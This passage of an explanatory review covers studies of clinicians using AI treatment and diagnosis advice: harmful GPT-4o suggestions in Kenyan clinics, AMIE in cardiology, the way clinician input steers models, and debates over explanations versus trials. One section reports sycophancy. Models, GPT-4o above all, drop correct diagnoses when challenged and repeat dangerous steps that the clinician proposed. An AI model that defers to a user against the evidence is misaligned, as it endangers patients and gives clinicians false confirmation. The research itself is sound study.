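Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column of the table does not support this, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with step-by-step reasoning and with little or none. They followed them much more often with the ranked list, although doctors are used to weighing several possible diagnoses. The comparison is rough because these rates come from only a few cases and GPT-4 erred on different cases in different formats.

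### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, added GPT-4o to its electronic records in 2024. Most of its staff are clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. They could press a button to get several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests and treatments for a patient.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 of these consultations. The panel found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%) and considered 37 of these a major safety concern. The most common problem was an inappropriate drug. Clinicians, who were supposed to catch harmful advice, fully adopted it in their final notes in 25 cases and partly adopted it in 42, a total of 67 of the 115. Follow-up reviews found no patients who had come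 to harm as a result.

Some of the model's mistakes were easy to check against the record. It expanded "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In another case, it wrote that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the notes did not mention hydration.

Checking the responses against a guideline would have been less reliable. The reviewers rated all but 14 of the 1,469 responses as wholly or mostly in line with local guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 responses with harmful advice had that rating. A response can mostly follow a guideline and still recommend the wrong drug for the patient or leave out a dangerous diagnosis.

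The reviewers also had safety concerns about 547 of the clinicians' own first notes, and judged that the advice helped reduce or remove a risk in 118 consultations. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients were better off overall. Agweyu and colleagues are concerned that clinicians adopted much of the harmful advice while leaving many of their own risky decisions unchanged.

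### Cardiologists who could question the model

Specialists may be better at catching mistakes, especially if they can ask the model about its reasons. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. Nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 patients who might have an inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist had AMIE's help and another worked without it. Those with AMIE could read its assessment and discuss it in a chat window. They also had the original scans and tracings, whereas AMIE had only written reports of them.

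Heart specialists who did not know which assessments had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. The specialists preferred the assisted assessment for 46.7% of patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%. The study used old records, so none of the assessments affected a patient's care.

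The cardiologists reported that AMIE had probably made a clinically significant false statement in 6.5% of cases. In one, it described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the scan report, and withdrew the statement when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, it concluded that one of two measurements of heart function must be wrong because they disagreed. The cardiologist checked the record and found that both were right. The patient had been treated between the two tests, and AMIE did not have the dates.

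In these examples, cardiologists started from the written reasons and checked them against the record. We can't tell from the examples how often the cardiologists caught AMIE's mistakes, because the count would leave out any false statement that nobody noticed. Also, when a model withdraws a false claim under questioning, that is reassuring only if it would have kept a true one.

### When the clinician's opinion steers the model

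Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found that many models do not reliably both give up wrong diagnoses and keep right ones when challenged. They tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. The versions of each model differed mainly in how much reasoning they did before answering. After a model had chosen a diagnosis, the researchers argued against it. GPT-4o gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one every time, but it also gave up a right diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. A clinician could therefore learn almost nothing from its agreement about who was right. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 usually kept their diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. They gave up a right diagnosis only 6–7% of the time and a wrong one 26–28% of the time.

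A clinician can influence a model's advice just by including her own opinion in the question. The researchers gave the models each case alone, then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and told them to do their own analysis. An expert's list made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, although some of that gain probably came from copying. A misleading list, which left out the correct diagnosis, made them 5.4 points less likely to include it on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

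The misleading lists also contained next steps that could harm the patient, including some that clinicians thought could lead to death. Over 20 attempts at each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these potentially fatal steps at least once, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their highest reasoning settings. A doctor who has suggested a dangerous step may then read it in the model's plan, with reasons attached, and mistake it for an independent second opinion.

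One remedy is to run the model many times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. Averaged over all the models, this cut repetition of the potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, though it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps. Another remedy, which takes less computation, is for the clinician to state her doubts. Adding a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the misleading input restored the diagnostic accuracy GPT-5 had lost, but the model did not consistently repeat fewer of the most dangerous steps.

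Lopez and colleagues also suggest asking the model for its analysis before telling it what the clinician thinks, at least with models that tend to agree with the user. The clinician could write down her own plan first, as participants did in one of the apartment-pricing experiments, and share it with the model only after it has answered.

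## Experiments on whether clinicians reject bad treatment advice

If a clinician writes down her own plan before she sees the AI's advice, researchers can compare it with her final plan to see whether good advice improved her plan and whether bad advice made it worse. She shows appropriate reliance if she accepts good recommendations and rejects bad ones. Accepting a bad recommendation is overreliance, and rejecting a good one is underreliance.

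### Measuring appropriate reliance

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of reliance. If an AI is right nine times in ten, a doctor who accepts everything will also be right nine times in ten, without having checked anything. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two separate rates:

adoption of good advice = cases where she changed to the AI's right answer / all cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right

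resistance to bad advice = cases where she kept her right answer / all cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong

A doctor who always copied the AI would score 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on dermatology questions and found that both rates were about 64%.

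The two rates leave out cases in which the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, which a review is least likely to catch. The rates also require a known right answer, which treatment decisions rarely have. Researchers who study treatment advice have therefore asked panels of experts to define good and bad choices, or invented doses so extreme that almost any specialist would object. Some have measured only how much the advice changes a prescription, which doesn't show whether the change was good.

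Many studies ask clinicians how much they trust a system instead of testing whether they reject its bad advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and note that people may rely on a system they do not much trust. They found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and in 20 of these the participants were novices in the subject.

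Clinicians' trust ratings can be misleading. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 written cases each. Each case included an AI diagnosis and recommendation, which were right in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11. The clinicians rated the wrong advice about 0.8 points lower than the right advice on a seven-point scale that combined trust, transparency and willingness to act on it. But they accepted half of the wrong advice (374 of 748 recommendations) and rejected 16% of the right advice. They made these mistakes even though they learned after each case whether the advice had been right, and won or lost points accordingly.

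Judged by the ratings alone, these clinicians seemed able to tell good advice from bad. The 50% is not a reliable estimate for practising nurses or doctors, because the study was a pilot that recruited through a paid online panel and did not independently verify participants' qualifications.

### Antidepressants chosen with right and wrong advice

For *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues recruited 220 American clinicians who prescribed antidepressants, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists. The clinicians chose a drug for each of 17 written cases of depression. Five cases had no advice. The other 12 had a recommendation that the researchers had written but presented as the output of a machine learning model. Eight of these recommendations were right and four were wrong.

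Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best (1 point), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice. The wrong recommendations were drugs they had rated worst, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. The participants' scores were the specialists' ratings of the drugs the participants chose.

The clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice. With correct advice they averaged 0.384, which was not significantly better, and with wrong advice they averaged 0.299, which was significantly worse. Their average confidence was almost the same in all three situations, at about 3.6 or 3.7 out of 5.

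The researchers also varied the explanation that came with the recommendation. Some recommendations had no explanation, and others had an empty one, which stated only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. A feature explanation listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The last kind gave prescribing rules of thumb, for example that a sedating drug suits someone with insomnia.

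| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest, 0.262, when wrong advice came with a feature explanation. This was the only explanation condition in which Jacobs and colleagues reported a significant drop from the unaided score of 0.357. Clinicians given the same wrong advice without an explanation scored 0.298, and the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.214 to 0.310 with the explanation, 0.250 to 0.345 without), so the experiment gives only weak evidence that feature explanations did further harm. It does give good evidence that they failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice.

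Of the four, the rules of thumb come closest to an interpretation, because they connect a fact about the patient to a reason for choosing a drug. Clinicians who saw them did least badly when the advice was wrong, but this could also be due to chance.

In every case with advice, the screen also showed a list of five drugs and a predicted outcome. When the top drug was wrong, the other four were still reasonable. The top drug always had a 70–80% predicted chance that the patient would stay on it for at least three months, even when the specialists considered it the worst choice. A clinician who relied on that number to judge whether the benefit was credible would have been misled.

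Underreliance lowered these clinicians' scores more than overreliance did. If they had always followed the correct advice, they would have scored 1 on those cases instead of 0.384. Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who said they were not familiar with it at all. Yet clinicians with more familiarity tended to rate the advice as more useful.

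The low scores also raise doubts about the experiment. The average of 0.357 is lower than someone would score by choosing a merely fair drug every time, so either the participants disagreed with the five specialists about much more than the AI's errors, or some of them did not try very hard. The researchers recruited participants through social media over two days and reused five patient descriptions with new names and ages. They also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model so that participants could not learn how reliable a particular system was, as clinicians in a hospital normally could.

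### How far a suggested dose moves a prescription

A clinician choosing an antidepressant either takes the recommended drug or picks another, but a doctor setting a dose can move part of the way toward the advice. Nagendran and colleagues measured this movement in 86 intensive-care doctors, who each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients with sepsis described on a computer screen. The doctors had no help for some patients. For others, they saw the doses other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's suggested doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with a chart of the features that mattered most.

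The researchers compared the doses for each patient with those chosen by doctors who had no help. The average difference in fluid was 90 ml an hour with the AI's suggestion and 85 ml an hour with the explanation added. For the vasopressor, it was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. When doctors saw other doctors' doses, the difference in fluid was 70 ml an hour, which was not significant. The researchers counted differences in either direction as positive, so part of each figure is probably ordinary disagreement among doctors. Even so, the AI's suggestions clearly affected the doses, and adding the explanation had no measurable further effect.

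Doctors who rated the explanations as useful followed the explained advice no more closely than those who did not. Some commented that the features in the chart made no physiological sense. Explanations are supposed to prompt such objections, but the average prescription changed as much with the chart as without it.

The experiment cannot show whether the influence was appropriate, because the researchers did not classify the suggestions as good or bad. An explanation that made doctors more willing to follow good doses and less willing to follow bad ones could also have left the average unchanged.

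### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Several of the same researchers then tested bad advice directly in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing a nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed the next hour's fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw doses that were presented as an AI's recommendations but that the researchers had invented. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe because they gave far too much or too little fluid, vasopressor or both. For example, one patient had infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure, and the unsafe advice sharply increased the vasopressor.

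After prescribing again, the doctors were asked whether they would stop the AI's recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152).

The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract includes doctors who would not have stopped the advice from being carried out but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The 29% rejection rate for safe advice excludes such requests, so the two rates are not comparable. Doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, in 57% after unsafe advice and in 36% after safe advice. Unsafe advice prompted more of them to ask, but many would have asked anyway.

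This is the most encouraging result in the research on treatment advice, but the conditions favoured it. The unsafe doses were extreme, which the researchers acknowledge may have made them easier to catch than real errors. The doctors had already committed to their own doses, so a very different number would have stood out. They had no other patients waiting, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively, on new patients.

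The doses they went on to prescribe are less reassuring than the decisions to stop. The researchers calculated how far each doctor moved toward the advice:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

If a doctor planned a dose of 0.10, saw advice of 0.50 and then prescribed 0.18, the advice would have an influence of 0.2, because she moved a fifth of the way from her plan to the advice. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor can therefore reject a recommendation as dangerous and still prescribe more than she would have without it.

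In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. The nurse persuaded only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, to let the unsafe advice go ahead.

Each recommendation came with four explanations: how much better the model rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important features, and the three past cases that had most influenced the model. Because no doctor saw the advice without these explanations, the experiment cannot show whether they contributed to the 83%.

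*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports some indirect evidence from eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI's screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all of the increase was in looks at the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 looks in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice.

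The experiment found no evidence that doctors spent more time on the explanations when the dose was wrong. We would expect them to do so if the explanations were helping them work out what was wrong with the dose, but the researchers note that 19 doctors were too few to rule out a difference. Doctors also do not need an explanation to see that a dose is several times too high. Explanations might matter more for moderately wrong doses, which this experiment did not include.

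### When unsafe advice is rare

A third of the recommendations in the simulated ward were unsafe. In a hospital the share should be far lower, and this changes what a doctor's decision to stop a recommendation tells us. Suppose that 5% of recommendations are unsafe and that doctors stop unsafe and safe advice at the same rates as in the experiment. Out of 10,000 recommendations:

| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
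|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 415 | 85 | 500 |
| Safe | 2,755 | 6,745 | 9,500 |
| All | 3,170 | 6,830 | 10,000 |

Of the 3,170 recommendations the doctors would stop, only 415, or about 13%, would be unsafe. The share was nearly 60% in the experiment, although the doctors behave the same way in both calculations. A hospital could not judge its doctors' vigilance by counting how often they overrule the software, because most of the advice they overruled would be safe.

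The review would still cut the number of unsafe recommendations that reach patients from 500 to 85, but it would also stop 2,755 safe ones, between six and seven for every unsafe one it stopped. This is worthwhile if an unsafe dose could kill and the doctor's own dose is about as good as the safe one she rejected, but not if the AI's safe doses are much better than the doctor's, because patients would often lose that benefit. In sepsis, nobody knows how the AI's safe doses compare with the doctor's, and several doses may be acceptable for the same patient.

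The rates would probably change too. Doctors who see one unsafe recommendation in 20 may look less carefully than doctors who see one in three, and a real system's mistakes would seldom be as obvious as the invented ones. Both would lower the 83%. Doctors might also accept safe advice more readily as they got used to the system, which would lower the 29%.

### Clinicians who take part of the advice

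Clinicians often respond to a recommendation in ways that a yes-or-no question about stopping it would miss. In 2023, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients with sepsis. The researchers had rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records and chose moments when its advice differed from what most doctors had done. Each clinician treated one patient without AI, one with the recommendation in plain text, one with a feature explanation added, and one with a ranked chart of five treatments that also showed how often doctors had chosen each.

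The clinicians rated the AI as 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the feature explanation than with text alone, and felt that the explanation increased their confidence more. But whichever display they saw, they chose the same direction as the AI for both fluid and vasopressor about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for clinicians who had not seen the advice.

The recordings show why the average moved so little. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and two accepted some part of it every time. Three either accepted all of it or rejected it, depending on how sure they were. Sivaraman and colleagues call the other 12 clinicians' approach "negotiating". These clinicians accepted the fluid but not the vasopressor, changed the amount, or postponed one drug to see how the patient responded to the other. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making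 for precision oncology* describes a similar range of responses to AI advice on radiotherapy, from disregarding it out of scepticism to judging it case by case.

Some of the clinicians used the displays for the kinds of checks that an explanation can support. One had assumed that a recommendation was based on the pressure in the large veins near the heart. The feature chart suggested that it was based on a kidney test instead, and the clinician spent extra effort trying to work out why. Another could not see why a low result on the same test would favour fluids over vasopressors, and went against the advice. A third was considering restarting vasopressors but gave fluids instead, because the ranked chart showed that very few doctors had chosen to restart them.

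Other checks depended on information that no display could have provided. Eleven of the 24 said they would next examine the patient, for example by raising the legs to see whether more blood returning to the heart improved the circulation, or by doing an ultrasound scan. They considered these tests more reliable than anything in the AI's data. An experiment on a screen leaves out such tests, so it may underestimate how well doctors catch bad advice at the bedside.

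The study included only 24 decisions for each display, and everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice could account for some of the differences in the ratings. It also had no standard for a good decision, so we can't tell from the results whether a clinician who took half of a recommendation made a sensible compromise or chose a mixture that neither the clinician's own judgment nor the model's output would support.

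### Better choices from poor recommendations

Sivaraman and colleagues ran a larger experiment from October to December 2025, using expert ratings as the standard for judging decisions. Five sepsis experts rated every possible plan for six complicated patients, 14 to 16 plans for each, and a decision counted as optimal if it had their highest rating for that patient. Then 228 American critical care physicians each treated four to six of the patients, with AI advice for all but one.

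The advice came from the system that finds 100 similar patients. On old records, that system had looked better than doctors overall but not in complex cases. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one of three advice formats. The first recommended a single treatment, the second listed two or three options to consider, and the third listed one to three options to avoid. The researchers expected the two lists to leave doctors more room for their own judgement and so reduce overreliance.

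| Advice | Optimal decisions | Estimate if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Single recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians with the single recommendation did best, and far better than they would have done by following it. But the only statistically significant difference between formats was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid (p = 0.002). The single recommendation's advantages over no advice (p = 0.077) and over the options to consider (p = 0.14) could be due to chance. The experiment therefore does not establish that any of the three formats helps physicians treat complex patients.

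Sivaraman and colleagues looked for an explanation in the plans that physicians chose. They arranged the plans in a grid, with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other, and called a plan adjacent if it was one step from the AI's. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. This increase was not significantly larger when the advice was good, so some of it was overreliance. But when the advice was poor, physicians who saw it also tended to choose adjacent plans more often (38.8% compared with 25.5%, p = 0.09), and adjacent plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

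The researchers call this advice adaptation. They suggest that a surprising recommendation made physicians look at the patient again and then move their plan toward the recommendation without fully accepting it. A few participants described doing this. One wrote that it felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision.

This explanation is plausible, but it depends on where the good plans were. With only six patients, the best treatments may have happened to be close to the AI's poor recommendations, so that taking one step toward the advice worked well by luck. If the best plan had been on the other side of the grid, the same habit would have led physicians away from it.

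Showing physicians options to avoid can do harm. When the system wrongly warned against good treatments, physicians chose those treatments only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without AI. Many participants also complained that they would rather know what to do than what not to do. The list of options to consider confused some physicians when it recommended opposing treatments with similar confidence.

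These results complicate the case for showing alternatives, because the physicians who saw the least information made decisions at least as good as those who saw more. Still, a list of options helps a doctor check whether the software has considered every reasonable treatment. The researchers suggest showing the single recommendation first and letting doctors open the alternatives if they want them.

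### Insulin doses with real and scrambled explanations

Insulin dosing is better suited than sepsis treatment to testing explanations, because doctors adjust the dose daily and can measure its effect on blood glucose. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that recommends doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Eight clinicians each chose doses for 40 cases three times, at least a week apart: alone, with the AI's dose, and with both the AI's dose and an explanation. The explanation used a method related to SHAP that also scores the contribution of pairs of inputs, such as yesterday's insulin and the glucose reading that followed it.

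The clinicians' doses differed from those of three specialists by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 units when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 units when they also saw its explanation. The overall improvement was significant, but the further improvement with the explanation was not. The gain was mainly among the four junior clinicians. Confidence rose at each step, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10. It also rose among senior clinicians, whose accuracy barely changed.

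The order was the same for everyone, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same patients again. The researchers did not report results separately for cases where the AI's dose was wrong, so the results do not show whether the explanation helped clinicians reject bad doses or only made them more willing to accept good ones.

A further test partly answered this. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanation so that its reasons no longer made medical sense, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the AI, measured by accuracy and confidence together, shrank and in some cases became a loss, especially for junior clinicians. Evidently the clinicians were reading the explanations and not just reassured by having one. But the test paired bad reasons with the AI's usual dose. It did not include a bad dose with good reasons, which is more dangerous in practice.

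The way He and colleagues developed their explanations makes that combination more likely. Doctors reviewed early versions and pointed out items that conflicted with medical knowledge, and the team added constraints to prevent them. In one case, a patient's pre-lunch insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3, and their post-lunch glucose had then risen. Doctors would take this as a reason to give more insulin, but the original explanation showed it as lowering the recommended dose. The team treated this as an error in the explanation, and the final version shows the same facts as raising the dose.

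But if the model did lower the dose because of those facts, the first explanation was faithful and the correction hid a fault in the model. The constraints changed only the explanation, so a clinician using the final version would see sensible reasons more often, including when the model had not used them.

### Why explanations help in some experiments and not in others

The wider literature is just as divided. Of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, 13 tested whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found a decline. The studies were mostly in diagnosis and used different tasks and explanations, so these counts do not provide an average effect.

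One reason for the disagreement is that the same change in behaviour can raise or lower accuracy depending on how often the AI is right. Suppose an explanation makes clinicians accept 5 percentage points more of all advice, good and bad alike, and that anyone who rejects bad advice gets the decision right while anyone who rejects good advice gets it wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, accuracy changes by

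0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = +3 points

If the AI is right only 40% of the time, the change is

0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 point

A study can report that explanations helped or harmed even when they did not help anyone tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But people did not override wrong advice more often: they did so 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Jackson and colleagues likewise found three studies in which explanations were more likely to lower clinicians' performance when the AI was wrong, and two in which they increased acceptance of correct advice. In two others, explanations of wrong answers lowered clinicians' trust in the AI, as its designers would hope.

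The results also depend on the clinicians' skill. Experts in the review tended to trust AI less and accept its advice less often. They therefore gained less from good advice but were better at resisting bad advice. Junior clinicians could benefit more from the AI, as with insulin, but faulty explanations could also do more damage to their decisions. An experiment with mostly junior participants and a good model will therefore tend to favour the AI, regardless of what the explanation contributes.

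Some errors are also easier to see than others. The intensive-care doctors stopped most of the wildly wrong doses. The antidepressant prescribers had to notice that a common drug was unsuitable for a particular patient, and wrong advice lowered their scores. The two experiments used different measures, so we cannot compare their results directly, but a clinician needs much less help to reject an absurd dose than a wrong one that looks reasonable.

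Clinicians might notice errors more easily if they were asked for their own plan first, since the doctors in the simulated ward had a plan to compare with the advice and the antidepressant prescribers did not. Nobody has tested this for treatment advice by varying only the order. Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. That could happen if the AI is usually right and clinicians are reluctant to change a decision they have already made.

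Nearly all these studies last a single session. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed how decisions changed over time. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* gives some reason to doubt that clinicians who used a system for months would learn where it goes wrong by seeing how their patients do. In its first experiment, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians, whatever they thought of AI in general, gave those patients more doses and then judged that the drug had worked better for those patients.

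## Whether proven benefit makes interpretability unnecessary

Experiments have produced little evidence that explanations help clinicians reject bad treatment advice. One response is to stop relying on clinicians to judge each recommendation and instead test whether patients do better when a hospital uses the system. If a trial shows that they do, it may not matter that nobody can explain how the system reached its advice.

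### The case for testing instead of explaining

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood.
2. Convincing explanations have led doctors astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false.
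3. A randomised trial can show that a treatment helps, whether or not anyone can explain it.
4. Doctors' own judgement is opaque too. When they adapt a treatment to a patient unlike those in the trials, it is often unclear what they relied on or whether a colleague would do the same.
5. AI should therefore face the same test as other treatments. If a black box is more accurate than a transparent model, insisting on the transparent one will harm some patients. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

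London wants more than good scores on old records before hospitals adopt a black box. He wants trials that compare the system with standard care on outcomes that matter clinically, and audits after hospitals start using it. He would also limit each system to the specific task on which developers have tested it.

The pneumonia model rated asthma as protective, but he does not think this shows that models need to be readable. He would instead work out which question the data can answer and test the model on that question. A trial would probably have exposed the mistake, but only after a hospital had sent asthmatic patients home, whereas the researchers caught it by reading the rules.

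McCoy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 by comparing explanations of AI with explanations of how drugs work. Evidence-based medicine ranks randomised trials above other single studies. It also treats laboratory findings about mechanisms as only indirect evidence that a treatment works, as Grote describes in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023). McCoy and colleagues value explainability only as a means to other things, such as better performance and trust.

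One reply accepts London's standard but disputes his fifth step. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) point out in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. Recommendations don't help patients if clinicians ignore them. Suppose a black box would prevent ten deaths per 1,000 patients if doctors always followed it, but they follow it only half the time, so it prevents about five. A transparent model that would prevent eight if always followed, and that doctors follow three-quarters of the time, prevents six. A trial of both systems in ordinary use would show this difference, so London could accept the result without changing his view of how to evaluate AI.

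London's argument is mainly about how a model works. His use of "interpretability" is close to what NIST calls explainability, and his examples do not show that doctors can use an output without knowing what it means. A doctor who prescribed aspirin in 1950 did not know how it worked, but she knew that it was for pain, how much to give and which patients should avoid it.

### Trusting a reliable process

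Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend black boxes on slightly different grounds. They imagine a system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. In their view, staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the software against known solutions and experimental data, testing whether its results depend on arbitrary modelling choices, reviewing its record in earlier use, and drawing on expert judgement.

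They also argue that a doctor who cannot tell whether a model is right cannot tell whether a second program's explanation of it is right either. This is a good objection to post hoc explanations, but it applies less to transparent models, which display the rules that produced the advice.

Reliability is difficult to establish for treatment because it requires knowing which doses were right. Researchers often use human decisions as the standard. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer conferences, included only studies that compared the AI's recommendations with those of a human team. High agreement would show that a system imitates specialists well, but not that patients live longer under its recommendations. Grote adds that under Durán and Jongsma's formal definition, a system could count as reliable by doing only slightly better than a poor one.

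Durán and Jongsma think that even a reliable system leaves open what to do. They describe a system that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Doctors who believe the same prediction could still act differently. Some would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others, also to be safe, would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma say that doctors must be able to explain to patients what the suggested treatments would involve, but do not need to explain the algorithm.

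Babic, Gerke and colleagues, who coined the term "ersatz understanding" for what post hoc explanations provide, also want regulators to focus on safety and effectiveness. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), they add that a tiny change in the input, such as a few pixels, can produce a very different explanation. They doubt that such explanations help assign responsibility after a mistake, because an approximate account of the model can mislead investigators. They prefer well-designed trials of how systems perform with their intended users, at least for riskier devices. Many physicians know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and reasonably rely on the regulator and other experts who have examined the evidence.

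That comparison is possible only if someone has run the trials. Babic and colleagues note that most medical AI devices in the United States had reached the market after their manufacturers showed they were equivalent to an existing product, usually without a clinical trial.

### A drug stays the same, but a model's surroundings change

Grote's main objection to London is that trial results carry over to new places less well for models than for drugs. A tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, while a model's performance depends on how staff label data, which machines they use and which patients they see. It can drop even in another hospital in the same city. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images it could not grade.

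This contrast is a matter of degree. Philosophers of science also dispute how far the results of drug trials apply to other patients, and London says that patients in the clinic often differ from those in trials. A transparent model would not solve the problem either, since Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new settings. The objection supports retesting a model in each new setting and monitoring it afterwards, which London also recommends.

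With McCradden, Joshi and others, London developed the comparison with drugs further in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (2023). A drug helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and for the right condition, so a trial tests the drug together with instructions for using it. London and colleagues want trials to test AI the same way. The instructions would cover the system's purpose and task, how clinicians should use its output, the performance it must reach, how well it works for different groups of patients, the conditions outside which it may fail, and how the hospital will monitor it.

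They cite research on Sepsis Watch, a warning system whose success depended heavily on nurses who urged the treating teams to respond. A hospital that installed the software without the nurses would be missing a major part of what had made the system succeed. They also cite clinicians who were comfortable using a model without understanding its predictions but had mistaken ideas about what it could do. Doctors need much of the information that belongs in these instructions to interpret a recommendation. London's later position therefore requires developers to specify much of a recommendation's meaning before they can prove its benefit.

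### Knowing when to depart from the average

A trial measures an average effect, and a system that helps most patients can still harm some. Here is an invented trial of AI advice on fluids, with 2,000 patients in each group.

| Patients in each group | Deaths with usual care | Deaths with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 without heart failure | 360 (20%) | 288 (16%) |
| 200 with heart failure | 40 (20%) | 52 (26%) |
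| All 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 340 (17%) |

The overall benefit is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01), but the harm to patients with heart failure is not (p ≈ 0.15), so the researchers could easily dismiss it as chance. If doctors had ignored the advice only for those patients, 328 people would have died instead of 340.

Drug trials have the same weakness, but doctors can often compensate for it. A doctor knows that extra fluid can overload a weak heart, so she may be cautious whatever the average result. Her knowledge is about fluid, so she can apply it to AI advice too, but she also needs to know whether the system has already taken the patient's heart into account. If it has, reducing the dose might correct for the same problem twice. The trial result doesn't show whether the system considered the heart, but a list of its inputs might.

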